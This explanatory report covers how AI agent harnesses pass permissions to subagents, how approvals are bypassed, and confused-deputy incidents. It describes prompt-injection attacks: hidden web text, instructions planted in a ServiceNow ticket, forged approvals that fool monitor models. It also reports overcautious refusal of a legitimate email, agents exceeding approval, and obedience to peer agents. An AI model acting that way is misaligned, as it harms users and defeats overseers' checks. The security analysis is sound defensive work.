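### Why an approved call never reaches the callback

In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can write a sound approval function and still find that it never runs for the calls that matter. The SDK checks each call in a fixed order:

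1. **Hooks** are functions that the developer attaches to run before a tool call. A hook can deny the call or pass it on.
2. **Deny rules** block any call they match.
3. **Ask rules** send a matching call to the developer's callback, `canUseTool`.
4. **The permission mode** may settle the call. The mode that skips prompts approves nearly everything that gets this far.
5. **Allow rules** approve any call they match.
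6. **The callback** decides whatever is left.

Once a step approves or denies a call, the later steps do not run. Suppose the developer writes a callback that refuses any payment above $240, and also lists `send_payment` in a setting named `allowedTools`. An entry there is an allow rule, although the name suggests a list of tools that the agent may use. Every payment, even one for $24,000, matches the rule at step 5 and goes through without reaching the callback. Anthropic warns that permission checks in the callback are "silently bypassed" for such a tool.

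Leaving a tool off the allow list does not block it, though the list's name may suggest otherwise. If a developer lists only the file-reading tool and chooses the mode that skips prompts, the SDK still approves shell commands and file edits. To block a tool, the developer must add it to a separate list, which the SDK checks at step 2.

The TypeScript version of the SDK prints a one-time warning when it detects some of these combinations, but it doesn't block them. The warning also doesn't cover allow rules from settings files, so a rule in a file that a colleague wrote could keep a developer's callback from ever running for some tool.

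Anthropic's remedy is to move the check into a hook, which runs before every other step. If the hook refuses a request, the refusal holds even in the mode that skips prompts. If it approves one, the deny and ask rules still apply afterward. The hook comes closest of the six steps to the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

Settings meant to require confirmation also differ in strength. An ask rule in a settings file sends the call to the callback even in the mode that skips prompts. A developer can instead mark a custom tool `always_ask`, but three of the permission modes can then approve the call before the callback runs. The supplier of an MCP tool can mark it as requiring user interaction, which prevents an allow rule from approving the call. However, the call goes to the developer's callback, so the supplier cannot be sure that a user will see it.

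### Five products that do have a screen

Michael and Roesner found similar gaps in products with a user at the keyboard. Their mid-2026 walkthrough covered the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up each product in a clean environment with a new account and, where the product allowed it, connected a test Gmail account or a local folder. They asked each product to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each permission setting, then revoked access and tried again.

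ChatGPT's chat mode required approval to access Gmail, but its agent mode reached the same mailbox through a remote browser that lacked this check.

The researchers took more care to confirm the Claude result, in which the chatbot created an email draft despite a "Needs approval" setting. They reproduced it in fresh sessions at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

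Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes reviews requests under this setting without telling the user. The browser's log marked the request as needing no approval, which is good evidence that the product did not ask for it. The evidence for why is weaker because it includes Claude's own account of its behavior, and such accounts are often inaccurate. Either way, the other choices were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not choose to be asked every time.

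Codex was more transparent because its automatic review was a visible setting. The setting was off by default at the time, but turning it on applied the review to every tool in the session. Automatic checks could also make a product stricter than its user wanted. For example, ChatGPT refused to send a test email because the requested text resembled a prompt injection.

The walkthrough covered few tasks, and the products now have newer models, so it is better evidence that such gaps occurred than of how often they occur today.

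### How many organizations let agents act without sign-off

Many companies have stopped asking for approval in at least some cases. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% said AI now decides and acts in cases that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems.

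If all respondents answered both questions, at least 21% of them let AI act without prior approval and cannot fully audit what it does. They are in the weakest position, because a record of past actions is often the only check left when nobody reviews actions in advance.

The survey covered 10 markets and comes from Illumio, a security company (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells products that limit what software can reach on a network. The 70% figure is also broad, since it would include a company that had automated one low-risk decision. Respondents reported more specific problems too, with about 26% saying an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval and 24% saying AI had produced or triggered an unauthorized action.

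A survey by the technology publication VentureBeat suggests more caution about changes to live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at organizations with autonomous agents allowed some such changes on automated test results alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. A fall that large in one month seems too fast to reflect only a change of policy, and differences in who answered may explain part of it.

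## What a subagent inherits from the agent that starts it

Suppose the payment assistant starts a subagent to list the unpaid invoices. The user has set permissions for the assistant, and a developer may have written separate ones for the subagent. The harness has to combine the two sets, usually without prompting anyone, and products do this in different ways.

### Five ways to combine permissions

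Let P be the set of actions the parent agent may take, and C the set that the child's own configuration allows. Let D be the actions that someone has expressly forbidden to the parent. The child's effective permissions, E, could then follow any of these rules:

- Copy the parent's permissions: E = P.
- Use the child's own: E = C.
- Take the union, which is everything either agent may do: E = P ∪ C.
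- Take the intersection, which is only what both may do: E = P ∩ C.
- Pass on only the prohibitions: E = C \ D, the child's own permissions minus whatever the parent is forbidden.

In the example, the parent agent has permission to read mail and invoices. A developer built the subagent for payments, so it has permission to read invoices and make payments. Listing the unpaid invoices requires only permission to read invoices.

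| Rule | What the child may do | More than the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Read mail, read invoices | Reading mail |
| Child's own | Read invoices, make payments | Making payments |
| Union | Read mail, read invoices, make payments | Reading mail, making payments |
| Intersection | Read invoices | Nothing |
| Prohibitions only, with no ban on payments | Read invoices, make payments | Making payments |
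| Prohibitions only, with a ban on payments | Read invoices | Nothing |

In both of the last two rows, the parent cannot pay anyone. If that is only because nobody gave it a payment tool, D is empty and the child can still pay. The prohibitions-only rule therefore protects the user only if someone wrote the prohibition down.

Intersection comes closest to least privilege here, but partly by luck, because if both agents could read mail, the child would keep that ability for a task that didn't need it. Intersection also rules out a design that many developers want, in which a coordinator with few permissions directs specialists with more. Under this rule, the child could not pay the plumber if that were its task.

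The child's-own and union rules allow that design, but they weaken the limits on the parent. An agent that cannot make payments itself can still make them by starting and instructing a subagent that can. A developer who chooses either rule also needs to control which subagents the parent may start.

Where a permission can also be set to "ask", intersection means using the stricter of the two settings for each action. All five rules describe only what the harness permits, and a credential the child holds may allow more at the bank.

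### Claude Code's rules for tools and modes

Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK treat a subagent's tools differently from its permission mode. According to a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent with no tool list inherits all tools.

According to the current documentation, the harness removes a few tools from every subagent, including the one for asking the user questions. Background subagents, the usual kind, get a smaller set of built-in tools but keep every MCP tool. A subagent that only has to read invoices would therefore also receive a `send_payment` tool connected through MCP, unless the developer excluded it.

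If the developer does write a tool list, the subagent gets only the listed tools that its parent also has. But one configuration field can give the subagent tools its parent lacks, by connecting an MCP server to the subagent alone. Since version 2.1.238, Claude Code has loaded such a server from a project's files only after the user has trusted the folder.

Tool lists also give only coarse control over what a subagent can do. According to Anthropic, an entry meant to forbid a subagent one shell command removes the whole shell tool. A subagent that has the shell but no editing tools is not read-only, because it can still change files with shell commands.

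The permission mode, which determines when the harness prompts for approval, follows a separate rule. The table shows what happens when a subagent's definition specifies its own mode.

| Mode of the main session | Mode of the subagent |
|---|---|
| Bypass (skip prompts) | Bypass |
| Accept edits | Accept edits |
| Auto | Auto |
| Plan | Plan |
| Manual, or deny instead of asking | The subagent's own choice, but never bypass |

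A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed only bypass, accept edits and auto as modes that a subagent could not override. The current version adds plan mode, so that handing work to a subagent doesn't avoid review of the plan. Since version 2.1.267, a subagent's own bypass setting is not applied. A subagent can still have looser permissions than a manual session in smaller ways, such as accepting file edits automatically.

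These rules prevent a developer from giving one subagent a stricter mode in a permissive session. This is a problem for a subagent that reads web pages, because it is more exposed to prompt injection than most. Anthropic warns that subagents may behave in less constrained ways than the main agent, and that inheriting bypass mode gives them full access to the system. The developer can still restrict the subagent with a short tool list, a deny rule or a hook.

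A restriction that the user typed only into the conversation may not reach the subagent. An ordinary subagent starts without the conversation and works from a task message that the parent agent writes. If the user said "don't pay anything until I've checked the totals", the subagent receives that instruction only if the parent repeats it. A fork, a subagent that copies the whole conversation, receives it automatically. Claude Code also withholds the project's standing instructions from some built-in research subagents, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that those subagents must follow.

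### OpenCode's plan mode

In OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a subagent starts with its own permissions and inherits none of the parent agent's allow or ask rules, according to Learn OpenCode's *Agent Permissions & Security*, an independent guide based on the source code. OpenCode then adds every deny rule from the parent's session, along with the session's rules about folders outside the project.

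A requirement to ask the user for approval can therefore disappear when an agent delegates a task, because only an outright ban would carry over to the subagent. If a user sets payments to "ask" for the parent agent alone, and the subagent's own setting is "allow", the subagent pays without a prompt.

OpenCode's plan mode lets an agent study code but not edit it. For a time, subagents did not inherit this ban either, so an agent in plan mode could start a subagent that could edit files. According to comments in OpenCode's regression tests for this fault, the harness passed on restrictions stored with the session, but plan mode's ban was stored with the agent. The missing check was in the code that assembled the subagent's permissions.

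The developers closed this gap in the spring of 2026. Their first fix gave the child all of the parent's prohibitions, which disabled teams with a heavily restricted coordinator, so a second fix passed on only the bans on editing. The tests now check that a child started from plan mode cannot edit, and that a coordinator's own limits do not take away an executor's ability to read files and run commands.

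OrShmuel22 (2026) pointed out in *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny* that a coordinator forbidden to edit still could not delegate edits to a dedicated subagent. The proposed change would drop the inherited ban whenever the subagent's configuration explicitly allows editing. It was still waiting for review on May 21, 2026, six days after it was submitted.

The proposal keeps plan mode's edit ban in force for OpenCode's built-in subagents, which have no express permission to edit. But a user's custom editor does have that permission, so it could apparently edit files again when started from plan mode. The problem arises because OpenCode records a plan-mode ban, which is meant to stop every agent from editing during the task, in the same way as a coordinator's ban, which is meant to stop only the coordinator. No rule for combining the sets can handle both correctly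 unless the configuration records which one the user meant.

Even with the fix, "read-only" overstates the restriction on OpenCode's plan agent. OpenCode enforces the ban on editing tools. But according to the documentation for AgentScope, a framework for building agents, the plan agent may also use the shell to investigate, and only the model's instructions keep it from changing files that way.

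Another product, PilotDeck, had the same gap between plan mode and subagents and did more to close it. A change titled *fix(permission): close plan-mode bypass via subagent and bash ask path* replaces a general-purpose subagent with a more limited one during planning. It also makes the harness refuse commands with side effects outright, so the user cannot approve one by mistake.

Users of the code editor Cursor have reported read-only restrictions on subagents that were too weak and others that were too strict. *Subagent readonly flag doesn't work*, from early 2026, describes a read-only subagent that edited code when asked. *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks* reports that read-only subagents could not write even a temporary file of their findings, and that the parent agent then looked for a report that didn't exist. Both are individual user reports, but the second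 describes a real problem with a strict ban on writing, since many parent agents collect their subagents' work through files.

### How eleven coding agents differ

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents as of July 2026 and found that none runs on a general-purpose agent framework. Each team has built its own loop, so the products could not have taken a rule for what subagents inherit from a common library.

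The products also vary widely in how much delegation they allow. Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent have no subagents by design. Mini-SWE-Agent is a research system of about 100 lines of code, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, by contrast, lets subagents start their own subagents. The table combines the findings of Barbaste and colleagues with the products' documentation.

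| System | What a subagent receives | Default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent | No subagents | None needed |
| OpenCode | Its own permissions, minus the parent session's prohibitions | One layer of subagents |
| OpenClaw | Tools under a separate policy for nested agents | A limit on depth |
| Claude Code | The main session's tools and often its mode | Three layers, 20 subagents at once |

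The OpenClaw entry comes from the change history of OpenClaw's *Sub-Agents*. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's cap of 20 in July 2026 to keep one message from starting an unlimited number of background agents. The cap does not limit the total over a session, and resuming a finished subagent can push the count above 20.

Limits of this kind reduce cost and the number of requests that reach the user, but they do not narrow what any agent is authorized to do. A single subagent with a payment tool can still send money to the wrong account. Restricting which subagents an agent may start is more useful for narrowing authority, and OpenCode and Claude Code both allow this to some extent. OpenCode can hide forbidden subagents from the model. Claude Code accepts a list of permitted subagent types for the main agent but ignores such a list in a subagent's definition.

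The caller can also choose the child's permissions each time. PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, has a tool for starting subagents that takes a permission mode with each call. A developer can make plan mode the default, but a call can specify a looser one, so the protection depends on whoever writes the call.

Combining permissions will probably get harder as harnesses begin to run one another. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenHands can use Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable backends, and that Omnigent, a system from Databricks, coordinates eleven vendors' harnesses. Intersecting the permissions of parent and child makes sense only if both sets describe actions in the same terms, but "plan mode" in one product may permit commands that another forbids.

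### The promise about Claude's workflow subagents

Claude Code also has dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a script that starts dozens or hundreds of subagents. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* listed limits of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run. It also stated that these subagents always run in accept-edits mode, whatever the mode of the user's session.

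PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* (2026) reported that this was untrue. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI vendors' risks, tested version 2.1.168 and found that subagents took on the session's mode. In a bypass session, they could run shell commands, call MCP tools and edit protected files without the prompts the documentation had led users to expect. Anthropic was about to turn workflows on by default for all users on June 8.

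Anthropic resolved the mismatch by changing the documentation. By October, it had removed the promise and stated that workflow subagents follow the ordinary rules for subagent modes, under which a bypass session still produces bypass subagents. An organization that had permitted bypass because of the June promise would need to reconsider, since the documentation no longer promises that protection.

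The corrected rule is stricter than the June wording for users who review every edit by hand. Under the June wording, their workflow subagents would have run in accept-edits mode, which approves file edits automatically. Under the current rules, subagents in a manual session stay in manual mode unless their definition sets another mode.

Anthropic has tightened two related checks. Since version 2.1.210, the keyword that starts a workflow works only in a prompt that the user types. Before that, the harness did not check who had written the keyword, so it also worked in a webhook message or a pull request comment. In auto mode, Claude Code also marks the script's instructions to each subagent as computed text, so the classifier doesn't treat them as the user's request.

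### Whether one approval covers every subagent

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) found that subagents acted under the main session's approval in 18 of 19 runs of Claude Code. Whether this is a failure depends on what the approver agreed to. Wang counts an approval as covering only the agent and session that received it, unless the configuration explicitly extends it. Wang acknowledges that this rule is a research stipulation that does not follow from Claude Code's approval dialog, and that an operator could authorize future subagents in advance.

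According to Anthropic's documentation, if a background subagent asks for permission and the user chooses an answer that lasts beyond that one call, the answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. Permission can therefore pass from a subagent to the agent that started it, as well as the other way.

OpenAI's Codex also made agents share their rules about commands, in a change titled *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default*. The change includes a test that one subagent, the "guardian" that reviews approval requests, does not inherit the parent's rules. This exception makes sense because a reviewer should not acquire permissions from the agent it reviews.

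The broad meaning is reasonable for many approvals. A test suite does much the same thing whichever agent starts it, and asking again for each of 20 subagents would mostly add to approval fatigue. Wang's narrow reading is more persuasive when the user's answer depended on what they had just seen. For example, a user might watch the main agent prepare a change, approve its upload to the shared code, and choose not to be asked again. A subagent could later issue the same command for changes the user has never looked at.

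The behavior in Wang's test seems to be how a session-wide rule is meant to work. But the rule is a poor basis for consent if the user doesn't know that it extends to subagents. A dialog that offers to remember an answer could include a short note that the answer also applies to subagents.

One agent's word should not count as a person's approval for another agent, and Anthropic does not allow it to. A message from an agent cannot answer a pending permission prompt. When a subagent reports its results, the harness adds a header with a warning that any claim of approval in the report does not carry the user's authority. The header is only advice to the model, but any tool call that follows must still pass the session's permission checks.

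### Lost prompts and looser settings

A subagent can also inherit too little permission to finish its work, so it has to ask for approval. In Claude Code, a prompt from a background subagent appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If 20 subagents each asked once every ten minutes, the user would face 120 prompts an hour and reach 50 in 25 minutes. Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command by the time they had seen 50 prompts.

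Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't reach the user. Anthropic's *Changelog* records an April 2026 fix for a permission dialog that crashed when another agent on a team asked to use a tool. In July, Anthropic fixed a fault that could cause a background job to be listed as "working" again when it needed the user's input, so a user who checked the list would have had no reason to step in.

Cursor had a more persistent version of this problem. *Background subagent can get stuck when permission prompt disappears* (Sagi_Rabinovich, 2026) describes switching between the main conversation and a subagent's until the "Allow" button vanished. The subagent then waited indefinitely, and the list of agents didn't show that it needed attention. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. Since version 3.17, the list has shown which subagents are waiting for approval, but at the time of that update the prompt could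 still be missing from the subagent's own view.

The same user later reported that a waiting command had run without anyone clicking "Allow". Staff called this a separate and more serious concern and asked for a recording. The cause is unclear from the thread, though the user's automatic-approval settings might explain it.

While the original bug remained open, the staff first suggested switching to a more permissive mode, which would skip approval for commands that matched the user's allowlist or sandbox settings. A user might understandably accept, because a stalled agent annoys them immediately and repeatedly, while they see the harm from a missing check only after something has gone wrong.

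Anthropic advises users to add allow rules before a long workflow so that permission prompts do not interrupt it. Those rules cover the whole session, so a user who loosens a permission for one subagent also loosens it for the main agent and every other subagent.

Some developers abandon allowlists. *feat(agentic): run loop workers under bypass + per-role deny guardrails* (xuwang) reports that headless agents stalled whenever they needed a command that wasn't listed, such as a new test runner. The developer switched all four agent roles to bypass mode and gave each a short list of forbidden actions. Tests confirmed that the harness still blocked force-pushes, which can overwrite shared history, and use of the edit tool.

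The deny list lets work continue, but like the allowlist, it will have omissions because nobody can list every command in advance. Omissions from the deny list are more dangerous because they let harmful commands through, rather than blocking useful work as omissions from the allowlist do.

A practitioner guide from Proxify notes that stalled agents are often waiting for a prompt nobody can see. As a safer remedy, it recommends running background agents in the mode that denies instead of asking, with hooks to enforce the safety rules. For a Claude Code subagent, this setting takes full effect only if the main session is in manual mode or already denies instead of asking. If the main session is in accept-edits, auto or bypass mode, Claude Code ignores the setting.

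## The confused deputy problem in agent systems

A payment assistant that isn't allowed to make payments can sometimes start a subagent that is, and the payment then goes through on the subagent's authority. Computer scientists have known about this kind of fault since the 1970s, when a compiler overwrote a company's billing records. An engineer named the fault "the confused deputy" in an account of that incident.

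### The compiler and the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run, was in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging information.

Tymshare also wanted to know which programming language features people used, so its staff had the compiler record this in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

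The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and told the compiler to write its debugging information there. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the license, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Neither the user nor the compiler broke a rule. The user filled in a field that accepted any file name, and Hardy doesn't say whether they meant harm. The compiler wrote its output where the user had asked. The operating system also applied its rule correctly, but the rule covered only the compiler's permissions. In a simplified version in UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, the system confirms that the compiler may write to the billing file but doesn't check whether the user may.

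Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's own directory would block people who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Barring it from writing the output anywhere in SYSX would block some users with legitimate access to that directory. Barring only the name (SYSX)BILL would mean changing the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Lists of forbidden commands for coding agents have the same weakness.

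The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct. According to Hardy, it became wrong when the staff granted the license, and they could have noticed this only by examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A company that connects a new tool to an existing agent faces much the same problem.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user's authority was meant for the debugging output and the license for the statistics, but the compiler had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, describes the license as ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program does without the program having to specify which permission it is using or for whom. A stored bearer token gives an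 agent ambient authority if the harness attaches it to every payment the model requests.

Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open the billing file on the user's authority would then have correctly failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and others needed authority over things besides files.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and carry permission to use it. In a capability system, the staff would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the file that should receive it. A user with no capability for the billing file would have nothing to hand over, even if they knew the file's name.

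He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems based on access lists, though he worked for a company that had developed a capability system. He also warns that systems that only added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

The payment assistant might hold a capability that permits one payment of up to $240 to the plumber. This would help less if the assistant held many such capabilities at once, because a language model chooses among the permissions it holds, and the text it reads can influence the choice. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, would have used each of its two capabilities for a purpose fixed in its code.

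### The formal condition and the salary database

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the problem as a condition on permissions. They let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy occurs when an agent carries out a logged-in user's task by accessing a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

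In their example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to read the human resources database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should use the employee's. The table adds two variations.

| Who asks | May the person read the database? | May the agent? | What happens |
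|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary employee | No | Yes | The agent acts as a confused deputy |
| A payroll manager | Yes | Yes | The agent runs an authorized query |
| An ordinary employee, through an agent limited to that person's permissions | No | No | The database refuses |

The employee in the first row is properly logged in, so a stronger password or a second login step would change nothing.

*Proof-of-Continuity* gives a similar definition but explicitly requires the deputy to use the privilege because of the user's request. Without this requirement, an agent that ran the monthly payroll while an employee happened to be chatting with it might count as confused.

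Read literally, both definitions are too broad. Tymshare's users presumably could not write to the statistics file, yet the compiler wrote to it every time they ran it, as Tymshare intended. An office assistant that reads colleagues' private calendars and replies only that everyone is free at three o'clock would also meet the condition. Siu and colleagues partly address this by adding that the agent "should act with the user's permissions". Somebody still has to decide when that applies, because it cannot be determined from the permissions in R.

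### Unauthorized requests and redirected agents

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for two situations that need different checks. The first is an unauthorized request, in which someone asks an agent for something they aren't allowed to have, as the employee did with the salaries. The second is a redirected agent, in which the user is authorized to do everything the agent can do, but a web page or document leads the agent to do something the user never wanted. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes the classic pattern as an attacker using input they control to misdirect a privileged program, whereas Siu and colleagues classify redirection by outside content separately, as indirect prompt injection.

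One definition of indirect prompt injection requires that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. Both conditions are necessary because agents often have to follow instructions written by strangers. If a user asks an agent to follow an online recipe, "bake at 350°F" comes from an unauthenticated source but serves the task, so it is not an injection. An instruction in a customer's email to send all customer data to an outside address meets both conditions.

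To stop an unauthorized request, a system has to compare the action with the requester's permissions. That comparison does not always stop a redirected agent. If a malicious invoice causes the payment assistant to pay a stranger, the check passes because the user is allowed to pay strangers. To catch this, the system would have to compare the payment with what the user asked for.

The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate both situations. Its tool for fetching records accepted any patient's number, so a logged-in patient could get another patient's history just by asking. Quarkslab then instructed the model to access only the current patient's records. The plain request now failed, but hidden text in a web page still exposed the other patient's data.

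Quarkslab fixed this by having the tool compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's own. It also suggested a simpler version in which the model cannot supply a number. The comparison stopped the hidden-text attack even under the original, weaker instructions. The model dates from 2024, and a current one would probably resist better. The fix worked partly because the attack targeted someone else's record. The comparison would not have blocked an instruction to send the patient's own record to a stranger.

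### What language models add to the problem

Hardy's compiler received the file name in a separate field, so an engineer could see which input had determined where the output went. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the contents of documents as one stream of text. Siu and colleagues note that nothing in the system directly records which of these inputs caused an action. A defense that needs this information has to infer it from the workings of a neural network.

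Surapani and colleagues add that a model's decisions, unlike those of an operating system, are probabilistic and depend on its prompt. They describe a user who authorizes an agent to summarize invoices. A message in the mailbox contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance subagent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The subagent holds a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

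The subagent in this example treats the request as legitimate because another agent sent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this tendency to training, since developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) found that every model it tested carried out a harmful request from a peer agent, though those models are now old.

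Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied the same tendency without an attacker. An employee asked an assistant a harmless planning question. The assistant could read only a public directory, so it passed the question to a specialist agent for human resources, finance or security, which could read the full record. The handoff did not include the employee's identity or permissions.

Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs across ten models. In one finance case, an employee asked about a project's budget and was entitled to six facts. The specialist returned four more, including a sealed vendor bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them on.

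The specialists could have asked about the employee's permissions, but they used the channel for questions in only six runs, always after reading the record and only to ask about business details such as the fiscal year. The replies also included the employee's identity and permissions, but no specialist used them to limit its answer. Ma and colleagues deliberately made the setup vulnerable, partly by telling specialists to value complete answers, so the 78% rate shouldn't be read as an estimate for ordinary products.

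They then changed the handoff so that trusted code attached the employee's identity and permitted fields. In 20 new runs, no restricted information reached the employee. These runs all used one model, not among the original ten, and with so few runs the true leak rate could still be as high as 16%. The code checked only that the handoff was complete, and the specialist model still decided what to leave out of its answer. This suggests that the specialists had mainly lacked a clear statement of the employee's permissions in the request.

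### Meta's support assistant and the Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool Meta had built to help locked-out users. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on June 1 that pro-Iranian images had briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Space Force's most senior enlisted member. A video circulating on Telegram purportedly showed the tool accepting a new email address for someone else's account.

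According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not check whether the email address the requester supplied matched the one on file for the account, so it sent password reset links to people who did not own the accounts. Meta wrote that the support tool itself "functioned as intended" and that the fault was in a separate code path.

According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, more than six weeks later. The filing lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek notes that the real figure may be lower because Meta's count could include owners who reset their own passwords.

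This was an unauthorized request, because the support system could send a reset link for any account but the requester had no right to one for an account they did not own. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers had simply asked. It doesn't quite fit the definition from Siu and colleagues either, because that definition assumes a logged-in user, and someone who needs to recover an account is not logged in.

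Meta's explanation is plausible, though it may sound like an attempt to excuse its AI. An ordinary web form connected to the same code would presumably have sent the same links. Making the assistant more cautious could not have made up for the missing address comparison unless the assistant had another way to learn which address was on file.

Meta says the attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the problem, and it promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back.

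### ServiceNow's discoverable agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and pass on tasks they cannot complete alone. The security company AppOmni found that this feature could turn a harmless agent into a route to more powerful ones (The Hacker News, 2025).

In AppOmni's test, a low-level user could create tickets but not read other people's. The user wrote instructions into a ticket's description. When an administrator later asked an agent to categorize that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited a second agent with permission to read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-level user's own ticket. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights.

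ServiceNow's access lists worked throughout and would have stopped the low-level user from opening the restricted ticket. But Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. No check compared the second agent's actions with the administrator's request, which was only to categorize a ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on but did not prevent this.

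The product's defaults also contributed, because ServiceNow automatically placed agents deployed to the same channel in one team and made them discoverable, often without the customer realizing it. Aaron Costello, who led the research, told The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer.

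That reply is a reasonable defense of agent discovery as a feature, since customers can change the settings. The defaults are harder to defend, because an administrator has little reason to review a grouping they don't know exists. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for this problem, recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. Separate teams seem more dependable, given how often people approve whatever they are shown.

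### Forged approvals in a four-agent pipeline

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured how far a false approval can spread and what stops it. In their pipeline, a Supervisor written in ordinary code sent each task to a Researcher, which gathered information. A Validator then approved or rejected the task, and an Executor carried it out on a test database of 1,000 email records. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and ran each condition three times with one open model.

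The researchers tried two attacks. In one, they replaced the Validator with a compromised routine that approved everything. In the other, the Researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the real Validator read a summary of it. They ran both attacks with and without two checks on the Executor: a signed token tied to the specific task, and a separate policy listing which actions were allowed on which resources.

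| Attack | Checks on the Executor | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised Validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | Token and policy | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 59% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 49% |

The design guaranteed the 100% in the first row, because the compromised routine never called a model. The second row is more informative, since the Executor refused every unsafe task even though the Validator had approved them all.

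Safin and colleagues then tested the two checks separately, against an attacker who had the key for signing tokens. The token alone gave no protection, while the policy alone stopped every unsafe task. A valid signature shows that someone with the key issued the approval, but not that the action is allowed. The token should do better against an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test this.

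The forged document never got an unsafe task through, even without the checks, but it caused the Validator to reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The difference between 59% and 49% is probably due to chance, since the checks on the Executor could only block tasks, not restore ones the Validator had rejected.

Another model call was added to remove claims of prior approval before they reached the Validator. This cut the share of legitimate tasks that were blocked from 49% to 7%. With this change, the Validator approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped them.

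This was an easy test because the policy covered only 13 kinds of action and the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks. A second version of the policy, written without using the labels that marked tasks as safe or unsafe, still matched those labels in all 60 cases. The experiment shows that a correct policy still works when the agents before it fail, but it doesn't show how hard it is to write one for a real company.

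The forged approval was also conspicuous, and less obvious claims seem more persuasive. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked models that monitor other agents to review risky actions, each with a note saying it was authorized. One hosted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, approved 6% of the actions when the note was marked as unverified and 98.5% when it was not. Agents that summarize or compress messages often dropped the mark even when no attacker was involved.

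Hu also tried telling the monitors to reject any unverified authorization. Some followed the instruction, some kept approving risky actions, and others began to refuse legitimate ones. Most of the models were small, so larger ones may follow the instruction better.

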